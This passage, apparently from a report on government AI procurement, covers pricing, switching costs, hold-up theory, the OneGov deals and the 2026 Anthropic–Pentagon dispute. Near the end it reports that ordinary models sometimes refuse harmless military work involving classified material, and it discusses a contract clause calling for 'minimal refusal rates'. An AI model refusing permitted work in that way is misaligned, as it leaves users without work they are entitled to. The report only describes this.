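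A fixed price isn't necessarily a bad deal, because bidders know that prices are falling. If several vendors expected the three-year bill to be $26.8 million, competition would push a flat bid down to about $8.9 million a year. The agency would overpay if it took a first-year price and repeated it for three years. Another risk is that the vendor knows much better than the agency how fast its costs will fall. An agency should do the same arithmetic before it relies on any long price offer, including OpenAI's 27-month deal with governments.

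### Yearly price checks and most-favored-customer clauses

The simplest remedy is to ask bidders for a schedule of falling annual fees. In the example, if the price of simple files falls 13-fold a year, the fees would be $12 million, $7.6 million and $7.2 million. The vendor keeps everything it saves beyond the schedule, so it still has a strong reason to cut costs, and the agency never uses what it learns about the vendor to set the fee. But if market prices fall faster than the schedule, the agency overpays, and if they fall more slowly, the vendor may lose money or cut quality.

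*Price benchmarking* adjusts the fee to the market instead. Once a year, the agency or an independent adviser checks the price of an equivalent service elsewhere, and the fee moves by some or all of the difference. The comparison should use other companies' prices, because using the vendor's own costs would give it the same reason to hide its savings as before. The vendor then keeps the difference if its costs are below the market price and bears the loss if they are above it.

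The main difficulty is deciding which services are equivalent. Published token prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, and a model with a low token price can still cost more if it needs three times as many tokens. Some prices are promotional and may not last. Vendors can time price changes to fall just after the yearly check. Public benchmark scores are too unreliable to determine whether two services are equally good.

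The agency can avoid some of these problems by using its own files. Each year it could repeat its bidding test on 360 newly closed files with several publicly sold models, to find the cheapest one that matches the accuracy in the contract. At 200,000 tokens a file and $30 per million tokens, this would cost about $2,200 per model, plus the time to score the answers. Comparing the models separately on simple and hard files would show which work still needs an expensive model. The test would leave out the cost of connecting a different model to the agency's records, so the vendor could fairly ask to keep part of the price difference.

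A *most-favored-customer clause* requires the vendor to give the agency any lower price it offers a comparable customer. Many vendors on the General Services Administration's schedule have accepted a version that ties the government's price to what a chosen customer or group of customers pays. The clause appeals to agencies because they do not have to know the market. It could also be useful if a vendor cut its prices for everyone else and left the agency on an old contract.

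As a well-known side effect, the clause makes discounts to other customers more expensive for the vendor. Suppose the vendor could win a new $5 million customer by offering 10 percent off. Without the clause, the discount costs it $500,000. With the clause, it also has to cut the agency's $12 million fee by $1.2 million, so it will probably not offer the discount. If many customers have such clauses, prices fall more slowly for all of them. In 1990, Congress began requiring drug companies to give Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, something close to their best private price. The companies then reduced the discounts they gave to large private buyers.

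Vendors can also get around the clause by giving another customer free engineering time or extra products, or by attaching a volume commitment that makes the two customers no longer comparable. To catch this, the agency would have to audit the vendor's private contracts, which a large AI company is likely to refuse. The clause also covers only this vendor's prices, so it doesn't help if a rival becomes five times cheaper.

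The agency should therefore rely on a yearly market check. If it uses a most-favored-customer clause at all, the clause should cover only the vendor's published prices, which anyone can see. The agency could buy one year with two option years, cap each option year's fee at the bidders' falling schedule, and let the market check lower the fee further. In the example, the caps would limit three years of service to about $26.8 million. The vendor might ask for a higher first-year fee in return for accepting the market check, but the agency would still save money if the increase were less than the roughly $9 million it saves compared with a frozen price.

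## Keeping the ability to change vendor

The price caps and the yearly market check protect the agency only if it can afford to leave. If moving the work would cost millions, the vendor can safely ignore a cheaper rival. This *switching cost* tends to grow as the agency gets more out of its first vendor's system.

Suppose that moving to another vendor would cost the benefits agency $6 million, made up as follows.

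| Work the agency would have to pay for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Connecting the new model to the benefit records and the caseworkers' software | $2.4m |
| Running both systems side by side for a month | $1.0m |
| Retraining 5,000 caseworkers for four hours each | $1.0m |
| Getting security approval for the new service | $0.8m |
| Rewriting and checking the prompts | $0.6m |
| Scoring a new set of test files | $0.2m |

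The connections cost the most to replace because engineers wrote them around one vendor's software. Staff also have to recheck all the *prompts*, the standing instructions for handling each kind of file, because a different model will interpret some of them differently. The agency needs new test files because the losing bidders saw the old ones. According to *Buy SI*, GSA's guide for purchasers (the government now calls AI "super intelligence"), cloud services for federal agencies must have authorization from FedRAMP, the government's security review program, or be in the process of getting it. GSA recommends reusing another agency's existing approval, which would reduce the cost of authorization.

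The cost of changing workers' habits is harder to estimate. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that habits bind federal workers to AI tools more than the technology does. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with her projects in it. The $6 million excludes the weeks when caseworkers would be slower with an unfamiliar tool. If each lost two hours a week for five weeks, at $50 an hour, that would add $2.5 million.

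### What the vendor could charge

Suppose that two years of service remain, that no contract fixes the price, and that a rival offers the same service for $12 million a year. Switching would cost the agency $24 million for the service and $6 million for the move, so staying would be cheaper at any price below $15 million a year. With one year left, the limit would be $18 million, because the agency would have only one year to recover the cost of moving. In both cases the vendor can charge at most $6 million more than the rival in total, so each dollar the agency takes off its switching cost reduces what it can lose by up to a dollar.

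Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account of hold-up in 1978. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily costs of $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500. The owner will accept because this beats the other offer and still covers the running costs, but would not have bought the press at that price.

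Their best-known example was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a ten-year contract signed in 1919. They argued that Fisher exploited the contract until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists reexamined the records in 2000 and concluded that no such hold-up took place, though Klein defended his account. Coase thought that a company's need for future business usually prevents this behavior. AI vendors have a lot of future business to lose. About 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude, Anthropic's model, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. These organizations can share their experiences with one another.

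Oliver Williamson described how competition for a public contract fades once the winner knows the work. In 1976 he published a study of Oakland, California, where Focus Cable had won the cable television franchise by bidding $1.70 a month, far below its rivals. The company then fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms. The city granted many of them, since replacing the company would have meant further delay. This was only one city, but an agency that accepts a low bid for an AI contract should watch for similar requests.

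### Improvements that the agency would not make

Hold-up does more damage when the agency expects it, because the agency may then forgo worthwhile investments. Suppose the agency could connect the system to state wage records to check claimants' incomes automatically. The connection would cost $4 million, be worth $6 million over the rest of the contract, and work only with the current vendor. When the two sides next negotiate, the vendor will know that leaving has become more expensive for the agency. If the vendor captures half of the connection's value, the agency receives $3 million for its $4 million and is better off not building it. The two sides together then lose a net gain of $2 million.

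Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained in 1986 how ownership affects this decision. No contract covers every situation, and an asset's owner decides how to use it in the situations the contract leaves out. If the agency owns the connecting software and any model can work with it, the vendor cannot threaten to take away its value. Even if this raised the cost to $4.5 million, the agency would keep the full $6 million and gain $1.5 million. But the vendor would have less reason to improve software that the agency can hand to a rival. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more. By that logic, the agency should own the connections to its records and the vendor should own the model.

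A more detailed contract does not necessarily solve the problem. Oliver Hart and John Moore showed in 1988 that two parties who can always renegotiate will generally invest too little, whatever price they first agreed on, if a court can tell whether a sale took place but not which side prevented it.

### Why a first year can be cheap

Vendors that expect to profit from switching costs later will cut their prices now to win the customer. If every bidder expects to collect an extra $3 million in each of the second and third years, competition will push the first-year price down from $12 million to $6 million. The agency then pays $6 million, $15 million and $15 million, the same $36 million total as three years at $12 million. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe this pattern of bargains followed by high prices in their 2007 survey of research on switching costs.

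The agency loses nothing in this example if it compares three-year totals, but it can lose a lot if it compares only first-year prices, because the vendor with the lowest opening price may expect to charge the most later. The agency's budget office also has to find $9 million more in the second year, which Congress may not provide. Staff will use the system too much while it is cheap and too little afterwards. The opening discount may also be smaller than the later increase if only two or three vendors can do the work.

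Switching costs do not always raise prices. Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi estimated in 2009, from American households' purchases of orange juice and margarine, that switching costs of the size they measured lowered prices, because brands kept cutting prices to win each other's customers. This finding may not apply to frontier AI contracts, because a household can change brands every week, while an agency chooses an AI vendor only every few years.

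### Fixing later prices with options

In 1995, Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt proposed a solution that assumes a court can tell whether the seller delivered, a slightly stronger assumption than Hart and Moore's. In their contract, the seller has the right but not the obligation to deliver at a price set in advance. They proved that with the right price both sides will invest efficiently, even if they can renegotiate. The seller's profit then does not depend on how much the buyer values the service, so the buyer keeps every dollar that its own investment adds.

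The US government's option years give the right to the buyer instead, but protect the agency's investment in the same way. If the agency can buy the remaining years at $12 million each, the vendor cannot raise the price after the agency connects the wage records. The agency keeps the full $6 million of value, so it builds the connection.

An option protects the agency only on the terms it defines, so the vendor can still overcharge for extra work, respond slowly to faults or ask a high price for access to a newer model. The agency also loses its price protection when the last option ends. If it then plans to use the system for three more years, a $6 million switching cost lets the vendor charge up to $2 million a year more than a rival would.

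Nöldeke and Schmidt's result covers investments that benefit the party making them, such as the agency's wage-record connection. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch raised a more basic objection in 1999, concerning investments that mainly benefit the other party. They showed that if the parties cannot promise not to renegotiate, a contract may be no better than no contract.

For example, fine-tuning the model on the agency's past decisions might cost the vendor $3 million and be worth $5 million to the agency over two years. Under an option at $12 million a year, the vendor earns nothing extra for the tuning. Without an agreed price, it might bargain for half of the gain, but $2.5 million would not cover the $3 million cost. The vendor therefore does not tune the model under either arrangement. A different option price would not help, because the vendor would receive it with or without the tuning.

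The agency's quality test partly solves this problem. In Che and Hausch's model no court can measure the benefit, but here the agency can measure accuracy. Suppose the tuning raised accuracy by three percentage points. The sliding payment of $60,000 a quarter for each point would pay the vendor $1.44 million over two years, less than half of what the tuning costs. To cover the cost, the rate would have to be at least $125,000, which would also roughly double the quarterly swings caused by chance. A simpler option is for the agency to order the tuning as a separate job with its own price and acceptance test.

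### The government's one-dollar year

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a program that negotiates technology prices for the whole federal government. That August, OpenAI agreed to give each participating agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Within days, Anthropic offered Claude at the same price. Google charged $0.47 an agency, and the search company Perplexity charged $0.25. xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months and, according to GSA (2025), assigned engineers to help agencies build Grok into their work.

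The offers had limits. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, says in *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* that OpenAI included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days and then sold credits for them. Every customer's deal ended on September 30, 2026, regardless of when it started. According to Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the $1 Claude offer covered only Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, not its larger ones. Google's customers had to renew at a per-user price that Carahsoft's page for the offer did not give, according to FedScoop.

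US procurement rules have long called selling below cost to win later business *buying-in*. The rules advise officials to prevent it by getting a price commitment for as much of the program as possible, through a multi-year contract or priced options. An agency that took a $1 offer had neither. Tillipman warned that agencies' initial leverage would "not survive renewal".

During the cheap year, the vendors could also see how much each agency used their tools. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected them to base renewal prices on that usage and be open about their costs. But vendors can also use this data to identify which customers would find it hardest to leave.

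#### An earlier free year

ProPublica investigated a similar offer that Microsoft made in 2021, after a series of cyberattacks on the government. Agencies on a cheaper Microsoft license could use a more expensive license's security features free for up to a year, and Microsoft sent consultants to install them. That license's retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. The Defense Department had resisted the upgrade for years because of its cost, but it began paying when the free period ended, as did many civilian agencies.

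Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company planned to keep customers this way, since they would be unlikely to undo the installation work. An earlier free trial of one security tool, which came without a team of installers, attracted fewer users than Microsoft expected. This suggests that the installation did more than the free price to keep customers, and that xAI's offer of engineers therefore matters more than its $0.42 fee.

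Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent request from the White House, and that agencies were free to choose other vendors. Some agencies may have paid because the attacks convinced them they needed better security. The evidence doesn't show which agencies paid for that reason and which felt trapped. ProPublica later cited the case as a warning to agencies considering the AI discounts.

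#### What happened at renewal

By August 2026, weeks before the three largest AI offers were due to end, agencies still had no public renewal terms. In September, GSA announced that OpenAI would replace its $1 offer with a 50 percent discount on metered use from October 1, 2026, through 2028, with no minimum spending. Anthropic extended its offer by one month, to October 31. On October 27, GSA announced a 40 percent discount on Claude, also with no minimum.

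Google has extended its original price twice. FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports the first extension, which ran to November 15. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports that the offer expired that Sunday and that a website update the following Tuesday moved the end date to February 28, 2027. GSA's November 25 price list shows each company's current offer.

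| Company | First price | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 an agency | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 an agency | The same price until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 an agency | The same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 an agency | The same price until March 2027 |

The change is expensive for heavy users. An agency of 10,000 employees who each use $20 of OpenAI's service a month at standard prices would pay $1.2 million a year with the discount. It previously paid $1 for the basic service. But OpenAI and Anthropic still charge the government less than their standard prices, which a vendor would not do if it were confident that its customers could not leave. Competition among the AI companies has so far limited what any of them can charge.

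Some officials also expect agencies to use less AI rather than pay whatever vendors ask. In ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicts that federal use will slow significantly over the following eight to 10 months as introductory prices end. If he is right, agencies depend less on these tools than Tillipman fears. That is plausible for chat assistants, which staff can use less from one day to the next, but not for a system that processes 2 million benefit files a year, because the agency would need to hire people to do the work.

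### A percentage off a price the vendor sets

GSA described the OpenAI agreement as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing". The discount percentage is stable, but OpenAI sets the standard price it applies to. If that price rises by 30 percent, an agency with a 50 percent discount pays 65 percent of the old price, an effective discount of 35 percent. If a newer model also used 30 percent more tokens for the same work, the agency would pay about 85 percent of what the older model would have cost at the old standard price.

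Neither GSA's announcement nor OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) includes a cap on standard prices. The best protection against a price increase is that private customers pay those prices too, so OpenAI would lose private business if it raised them sharply. This protection would be weaker for services with separate government prices, such as models in specially secured environments. It also doesn't help if OpenAI retires a cheap model that suited the agency and keeps only more expensive ones.

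The discount may also end before the agency's contract does. If the benefits agency signs now and the build takes six months, its third year of service will begin in mid-2029, after both OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounts have expired. A bill of $12 million at half price would then be $24 million at the standard price. If a rival charges $12 million and one year remains, the agency would switch rather than pay more than $18 million, but that is still a 50 percent increase.

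Unlike a percentage discount, the capped fees for the option years would prevent such an increase. GSA allows agencies to negotiate orders beyond the OneGov terms, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has already won its own technology discounts, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). Because the new agreements have no minimum, a buyer can leave without owing anything, but the vendor has little reason to invest in one agency's work.

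#### What the savings figure counts

By September 2026, GSA had credited OneGov with about $1.68 billion in savings, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. In late October, it put the total at more than $1.8 billion, including about $1.6 billion from AI. A GSA spokesperson explained in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026) that the agency subtracts the price paid from the standard commercial price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where it lacks purchase data, it adds the savings that vendors report.

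These figures measure the discount, which equals the money saved only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same quantity at full price. GSA says the AI agreements expanded access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees, so $1.4 billion is $400 per employee. Agencies would probably not have bought $400 of AI for each of them, and many may never have used it. If agencies would have bought a quarter as much at full price, they saved about $350 million.

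Under the new contracts, the same method can show larger savings when the government spends more. If OpenAI raised its standard price by 30 percent and agencies used the same amount, both their spending and the reported savings would rise by 30 percent. Heavier use would also raise both. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. At a 40 percent discount, the government would have to spend $1.5 billion on Claude to save that much.

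### Making it cheaper to leave

The right to choose another vendor is of little use to an agency that cannot afford to switch. GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. In the questions and answers published with *OneGov IT*, GSA points out that agencies choose their own products and must still follow the usual competition rules for each order.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agency spending, issued memorandum M-25-22, directing agencies to protect themselves against lock-in. Their contracts should include terms on moving data and models, transferring the vendor's knowledge to government staff, and making prices and licenses clear. The memorandum covers solicitations issued from about October 2025 onward but exempts national security systems. Because it binds only agencies, a vendor has these duties only if its contract includes them. GSA presented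 the $1 offers as support for M-25-22, although the public terms often omitted the price agencies would pay afterward.

The record of the system's mistakes may be the most useful thing an agency can take to a new vendor. If the benefits system gets 10 percent of files wrong and caseworkers correct them, the agency collects 200,000 corrected decisions a year. A new vendor could use them to tune its own model and find out which cases are hard. The agency should keep these records, its prompts and its test files on its own computers, in a format that any vendor can read. The agency cannot take a fine-tuned version of a closed model, because the vendor will not release it.

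GSA's new AI contract clause gives the government broad rights over its data and custom work while vendors keep their models, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Under OneGov, Microsoft waives its fees for moving data out of its cloud, and Google halves some of its fees for this.

#### Buying through a platform

The Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, recommends in a white paper that agencies buy access to many models through one platform (reported in Washington Technology, *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations*, 2026). It also asks the administration to publish each discount's end date and expected price increase, and asks contractors to give agencies renewal estimates in good time. Those two measures would cost very little and would have helped agencies in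 2026.

The platform proposal would make it cheaper to change models. The benefits agency might only have to rework its prompts and score new files, which would cost $800,000. A model vendor with two years left could therefore charge at most $12.4 million a year against a rival's $12 million. But the connections, security approval and staff habits would be tied to the platform, so its operator would gain most of the bargaining power the model vendor had lost. Several of the group's members sell such platforms.

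#### Using more than one vendor

A buyer can also keep a second supplier ready. In 1984 the US Air Force began splitting its fighter engine orders between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, and it got better warranty terms as the companies competed. Economists are generally less enthusiastic about splitting orders. In 1989 James Anton and Dennis Yao showed that suppliers who can each expect a share of the order may bid less aggressively than they would if the winner took everything. The same year, Michael Riordan and David Sappington found that a buyer often does better with a single source, because a developer that expects to lose later production to a rival puts less effort into development.

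This last objection is weaker for AI models, since a company will develop its next model whether or not one agency splits its order. It applies more strongly to custom work, such as tuning a model on benefit files. A vendor can also gain by inviting competition. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in 1988 that a monopolist may want a second source, because customers who fear high prices later will not invest in its product. An AI company does something similar when it releases a model's weights, since any cloud company can then run the model. Offering a closed model through several clouds protects customers much less, because the developer still controls it. Thomas suggests open-weight models as a cheaper alternative for agencies, although many come from foreign developers, which limits their federal use.

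The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies keep it from depending on a single supplier, but they do not make the suppliers interchangeable. If one office builds its intelligence reports around one model and a second office builds its maintenance schedules around another model, each still faces the full cost of moving its work. The agreements would give an office bargaining power if it kept its data and connections usable with at least two of the models and regularly tested the alternative.

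The benefits agency can work out how much of this protection is worth buying. In the table, a standby vendor has security approval, working prompts and recent test scores, but processes no claims. The costs are assumptions about what each measure would add over three years.

| Measure | Extra cost | Cost of leaving | Most the vendor could charge per year, with two years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6.0m | $15.0m |
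| The agency owns connections that work with any model | $1.0m | $4.4m | $14.2m |
| The same, with a standby vendor | $2.2m | $2.8m | $13.4m |
| A second vendor that processes a fifth of the files | $5.0m | $1.0m | $12.5m |

Owning the connections costs $1 million and removes up to $1.6 million of exposure, and the benefit continues after the contract ends. Adding the standby vendor costs another $1.2 million and removes up to $1.6 million more. The full second vendor at best breaks even, and only if the first vendor would have charged as much as it could. Priced options make all three measures less valuable because they already cap the price during the contract.

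A second vendor also lets the agency keep processing claims if the first has a long outage or becomes unavailable for political reasons. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, GSA ordered the company removed from its central AI platform, then reversed the decision after a court injunction, according to NDTV Profit (2026). For an agency that pays people's living costs, that reason alone might justify the $5 million.

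A good time for the agency to compare vendors is when its current vendor replaces the model. The agency then has to recheck its prompts and score new files, so it must spend $800,000 of the cost of leaving whether or not it leaves. It should give the same files to the standby vendor before it accepts the new model.

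## When the government rewrites or ends the deal

A vendor can exploit a captive customer, but an agency can also exploit a vendor that has spent money on work no other customer wants. Unlike a private customer, the agency can end almost any contract under its own rules, and it belongs to a government that can change the law.

### Why the government can walk away

Most US federal contracts include *termination for convenience*, the government's right to end a contract even if the vendor is not at fault. The government then pays for work done but not for lost profit. An agency only has to determine that termination is "in the Government's interest", according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. A private customer that ended a three-year contract early would normally owe the vendor its expected profit on the remaining years.

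Courts seldom interfere when the government terminates a contract for convenience. In 1982 the US Court of Claims refused to let the Navy use this right to escape a promise to give one firm all its pest-control work, because the Navy had known of a cheaper source when it signed. But a federal appeals court narrowed that precedent in 1996, and a vendor now generally has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. An agency with option years doesn't need to terminate, since it can decline the next year and owe nothing. Other transaction agreements, such as those of July 2025, fall outside the standard clauses, so the parties negotiate their own exit terms.

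Because Congress provides funding yearly, a vendor can also lose a contract that the agency wanted to keep. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials may not promise money that Congress has not yet provided, but federal law allows some contracts of up to five years. If Congress then declines to fund a later year, the government cancels the contract and pays the vendor a cancellation charge, up to a ceiling set in the contract.

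General laws and regulations can hurt a vendor too. In 1925 the Supreme Court denied damages to a buyer of surplus army silk who lost money when another federal body stopped rail shipments of silk. The Court held that the government, as a contractor, does not have to pay for the effects of its general public acts.

*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) set a limit on that immunity. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count the losses they took on as an asset called goodwill, which helped them meet the legal minimum for capital. Congress abolished this treatment in 1989, leaving many of the buyers short of capital, and regulators seized some of them. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts. According to the main opinion, the government had promised to bear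 the cost if the law changed, not to keep the law the same. Congress was therefore free to change the law, but the government owed damages. The justices also worried that a government free to escape such promises would find it harder to make contracts at all. Damages took years to resolve. Glendale Federal, one of the institutions, sued in 1990, and in 2004 an appeals court upheld its award of about $381 million.

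*Winstar* helps a vendor only if the government has actually promised it something. The Pentagon had committed so little of the $200 million ceiling on each of its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI that it could have dropped either company without breaking much of a promise.

### How vendors respond

A vendor that expects to lose its investment will invest less, as will an agency that fears hold-up. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in five countries in 1994 and found that private companies invested where governments could not easily go back on their promises. In Jamaica, a regulator with wide discretion held prices down, investment largely stopped, and the government eventually bought the company. Investment recovered in the late 1980s under a license that guaranteed the owners a rate of return. The pattern fits the theory, though five countries are too few to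 rule out other causes.

An AI vendor can protect itself in the same way by selling every agency the standard product. It can also ask for money up front, as the benefits agency's vendor does by charging $20 million for the build. US law generally forbids paying for services in advance, but an agency can pay for each completed stage of a build, and the law makes exceptions for some subscriptions. Or the vendor can run the system on its own computers and stop the service if the customer breaks the agreement. This puts the buyer at risk, because the vendor could also stop the service without good reason.

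### What a termination payment costs

Suppose the benefits agency has two years of service left at $12 million a year and asks for a special version of the model that runs on computers reserved for government records. The vendor would spend $10 million to make it and $6 million a year to run it. No other customer wants it. The vendor earns $6 million in each year of service, so two years would leave it a profit of $2 million and one year would leave it a loss of $4 million. If *p* is the chance that the agency leaves after the first year, the vendor's expected profit in millions of dollars is

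6 + 6(1 − *p*) − 10 = 2 − 6*p*

The vendor expects to lose money if *p* is above one in three, so it will refuse to build the special version, even if the agency would probably stay and the version is worth far more than it costs.

The agency can solve this by promising to pay $4 million if it leaves early. The vendor then recovers its $10 million in either case and makes a profit if the agency stays.

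| Chance that the agency leaves after a year | Vendor's expected profit without the payment | Vendor's expected profit with it | Agency's average cost of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.4m | $1.8m | $0.4m |
| 25% | $0.5m | $1.5m | $1.0m |
| One in three | $0 | $1.3m | $1.3m |
| 50% | –$1.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m |

A lower fee may offset the payment's average cost to the agency. If both sides put the chance of leaving at 50 percent, the vendor needs about $12.67 million a year without the payment but only $11.33 million with it. Either way, the agency spends $19 million on average.

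Promising a termination payment costs the agency less than raising the fee when the agency knows it will probably stay but the vendor does not know this. Suppose the true chance of leaving is 10 percent but the vendor fears it is 50 percent. On average, raising the fee to $12.67 million would cost the agency about $1.3 million, while the termination payment would cost it $400,000. An agency that secretly planned to leave would expect to make the payment, so offering it is also good evidence that the agency intends to stay.

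The promise also makes the agency less flexible. After the first year, leaving saves it $8 million instead of $12 million, so it will keep a service worth only $9 million to it. Keeping the service is still efficient because the vendor spends $6 million to provide it. Ignoring switching costs, a rival that could do the work for less than $6 million could still win the agency's business by charging under $8 million. A termination payment above $6 million would shut out some cheaper rivals, a danger that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton analyzed in 1987.

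The agency's budget office will probably object more strongly to setting aside $4 million for a payment it may never make. Multi-year contracts usually provide for such a payment through a cancellation ceiling. The contract should fix the sum in advance, because refunding whatever the vendor has spent would reward overspending. The vendor should receive the money only if it has delivered a special version that passed its acceptance test, and should get nothing if the agency leaves because the service failed. That exception gives the agency a reason to allege failure when it just wants to leave, so the contract should use the scored quarterly files to determine whether the service failed.

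### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 tested what a vendor can do when the government wants new terms. Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon since 2024 and supplied its models through partner companies' platforms. A usage policy and a government addendum barred using the models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it began using the models. The Pentagon also gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

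In September 2025 the two sides were negotiating over GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million personnel access to leading AI models. By Anthropic's account, the department first insisted on "all lawful uses" during those talks. Anthropic offered to relax its other limits but kept those two. Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor in the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. The General Services Administration included a similar license in the first draft of its own AI clause.

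The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth's memorandum calls for models free from usage policies that may restrict lawful military applications. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they use it, which is harder to know if the vendor has trained it to refuse some tasks. Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

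Anthropic's chief executive agreed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that today's models are too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A rule that permits every lawful use would permit that. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, limits on these two uses had not held back the military's use of its models.

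Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and, by Anthropic's account, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to take Claude on the government's terms. That 1950 law lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders for national defense. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon's real worry was dependence, because the more a buyer relies on a system, the more it has to fear from its supplier's conditions.

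Anthropic refused on February 26 and offered to help move the work to another provider. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, while requiring it to keep serving the military for up to six months. "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

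Even so, negotiations continued. On March 4, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Later that day, Anthropic received formal notice of its designation. The department canceled the $200 million agreement and told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

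### OpenAI's agreement and the disputed text

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth announced the designation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes some of the terms. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but may not use it to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits.

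The company relies more on control of the system than on this wording. It runs the models in the cloud, decides which safeguards to apply, updates the software that screens requests, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. It says it could verify for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits, and could terminate the contract if not. Anthropic had stricter wording but less control, because it could not see how anyone used Claude once a partner had installed it on the military's systems. It would have had trouble detecting a violation, let alone proving one in court.

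The new agreement changed within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon after widespread criticism that the deal left room for mass domestic surveillance. On March 2, OpenAI published additional language that the two sides had agreed on but, according to Axios, not yet formally signed. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially purchased data, the practice Amodei had warned about. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using its services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it open to argument whether the ban covers surveillance that collects Americans' data as a by-product.

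Vendors rarely get better terms from the government days after signing, as OpenAI did. OpenAI probably benefited because the Pentagon had just publicly expelled Anthropic and would have looked foolish if the replacement had left too. The public criticism put pressure on both sides, so the change is weak evidence about how much bargaining power OpenAI had.

Another part of OpenAI's terms remains in dispute. Contract documents obtained by The Intercept include a clause describing the "Mission Models" that OpenAI was to test and refine as having "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the version containing this clause. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the text was final, then withdrew that confirmation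 hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an early draft and removed it when the company objected. A Pentagon spokesperson says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. The government blacked out the matching passage in the February 27 agreement, so outsiders cannot check either account.

Even if the phrase was once final, its meaning is uncertain. Khlaaf thinks it probably referred to a model with few or no safeguards. But ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless military work because it involves classified material, and Anthropic trained its own government models to handle such material better. A low refusal rate could therefore describe a model with fewer safeguards or one that handles classified material better. A contract that used the term would need to list which requests the model should accept and which it should still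 refuse.

### What the courts decided

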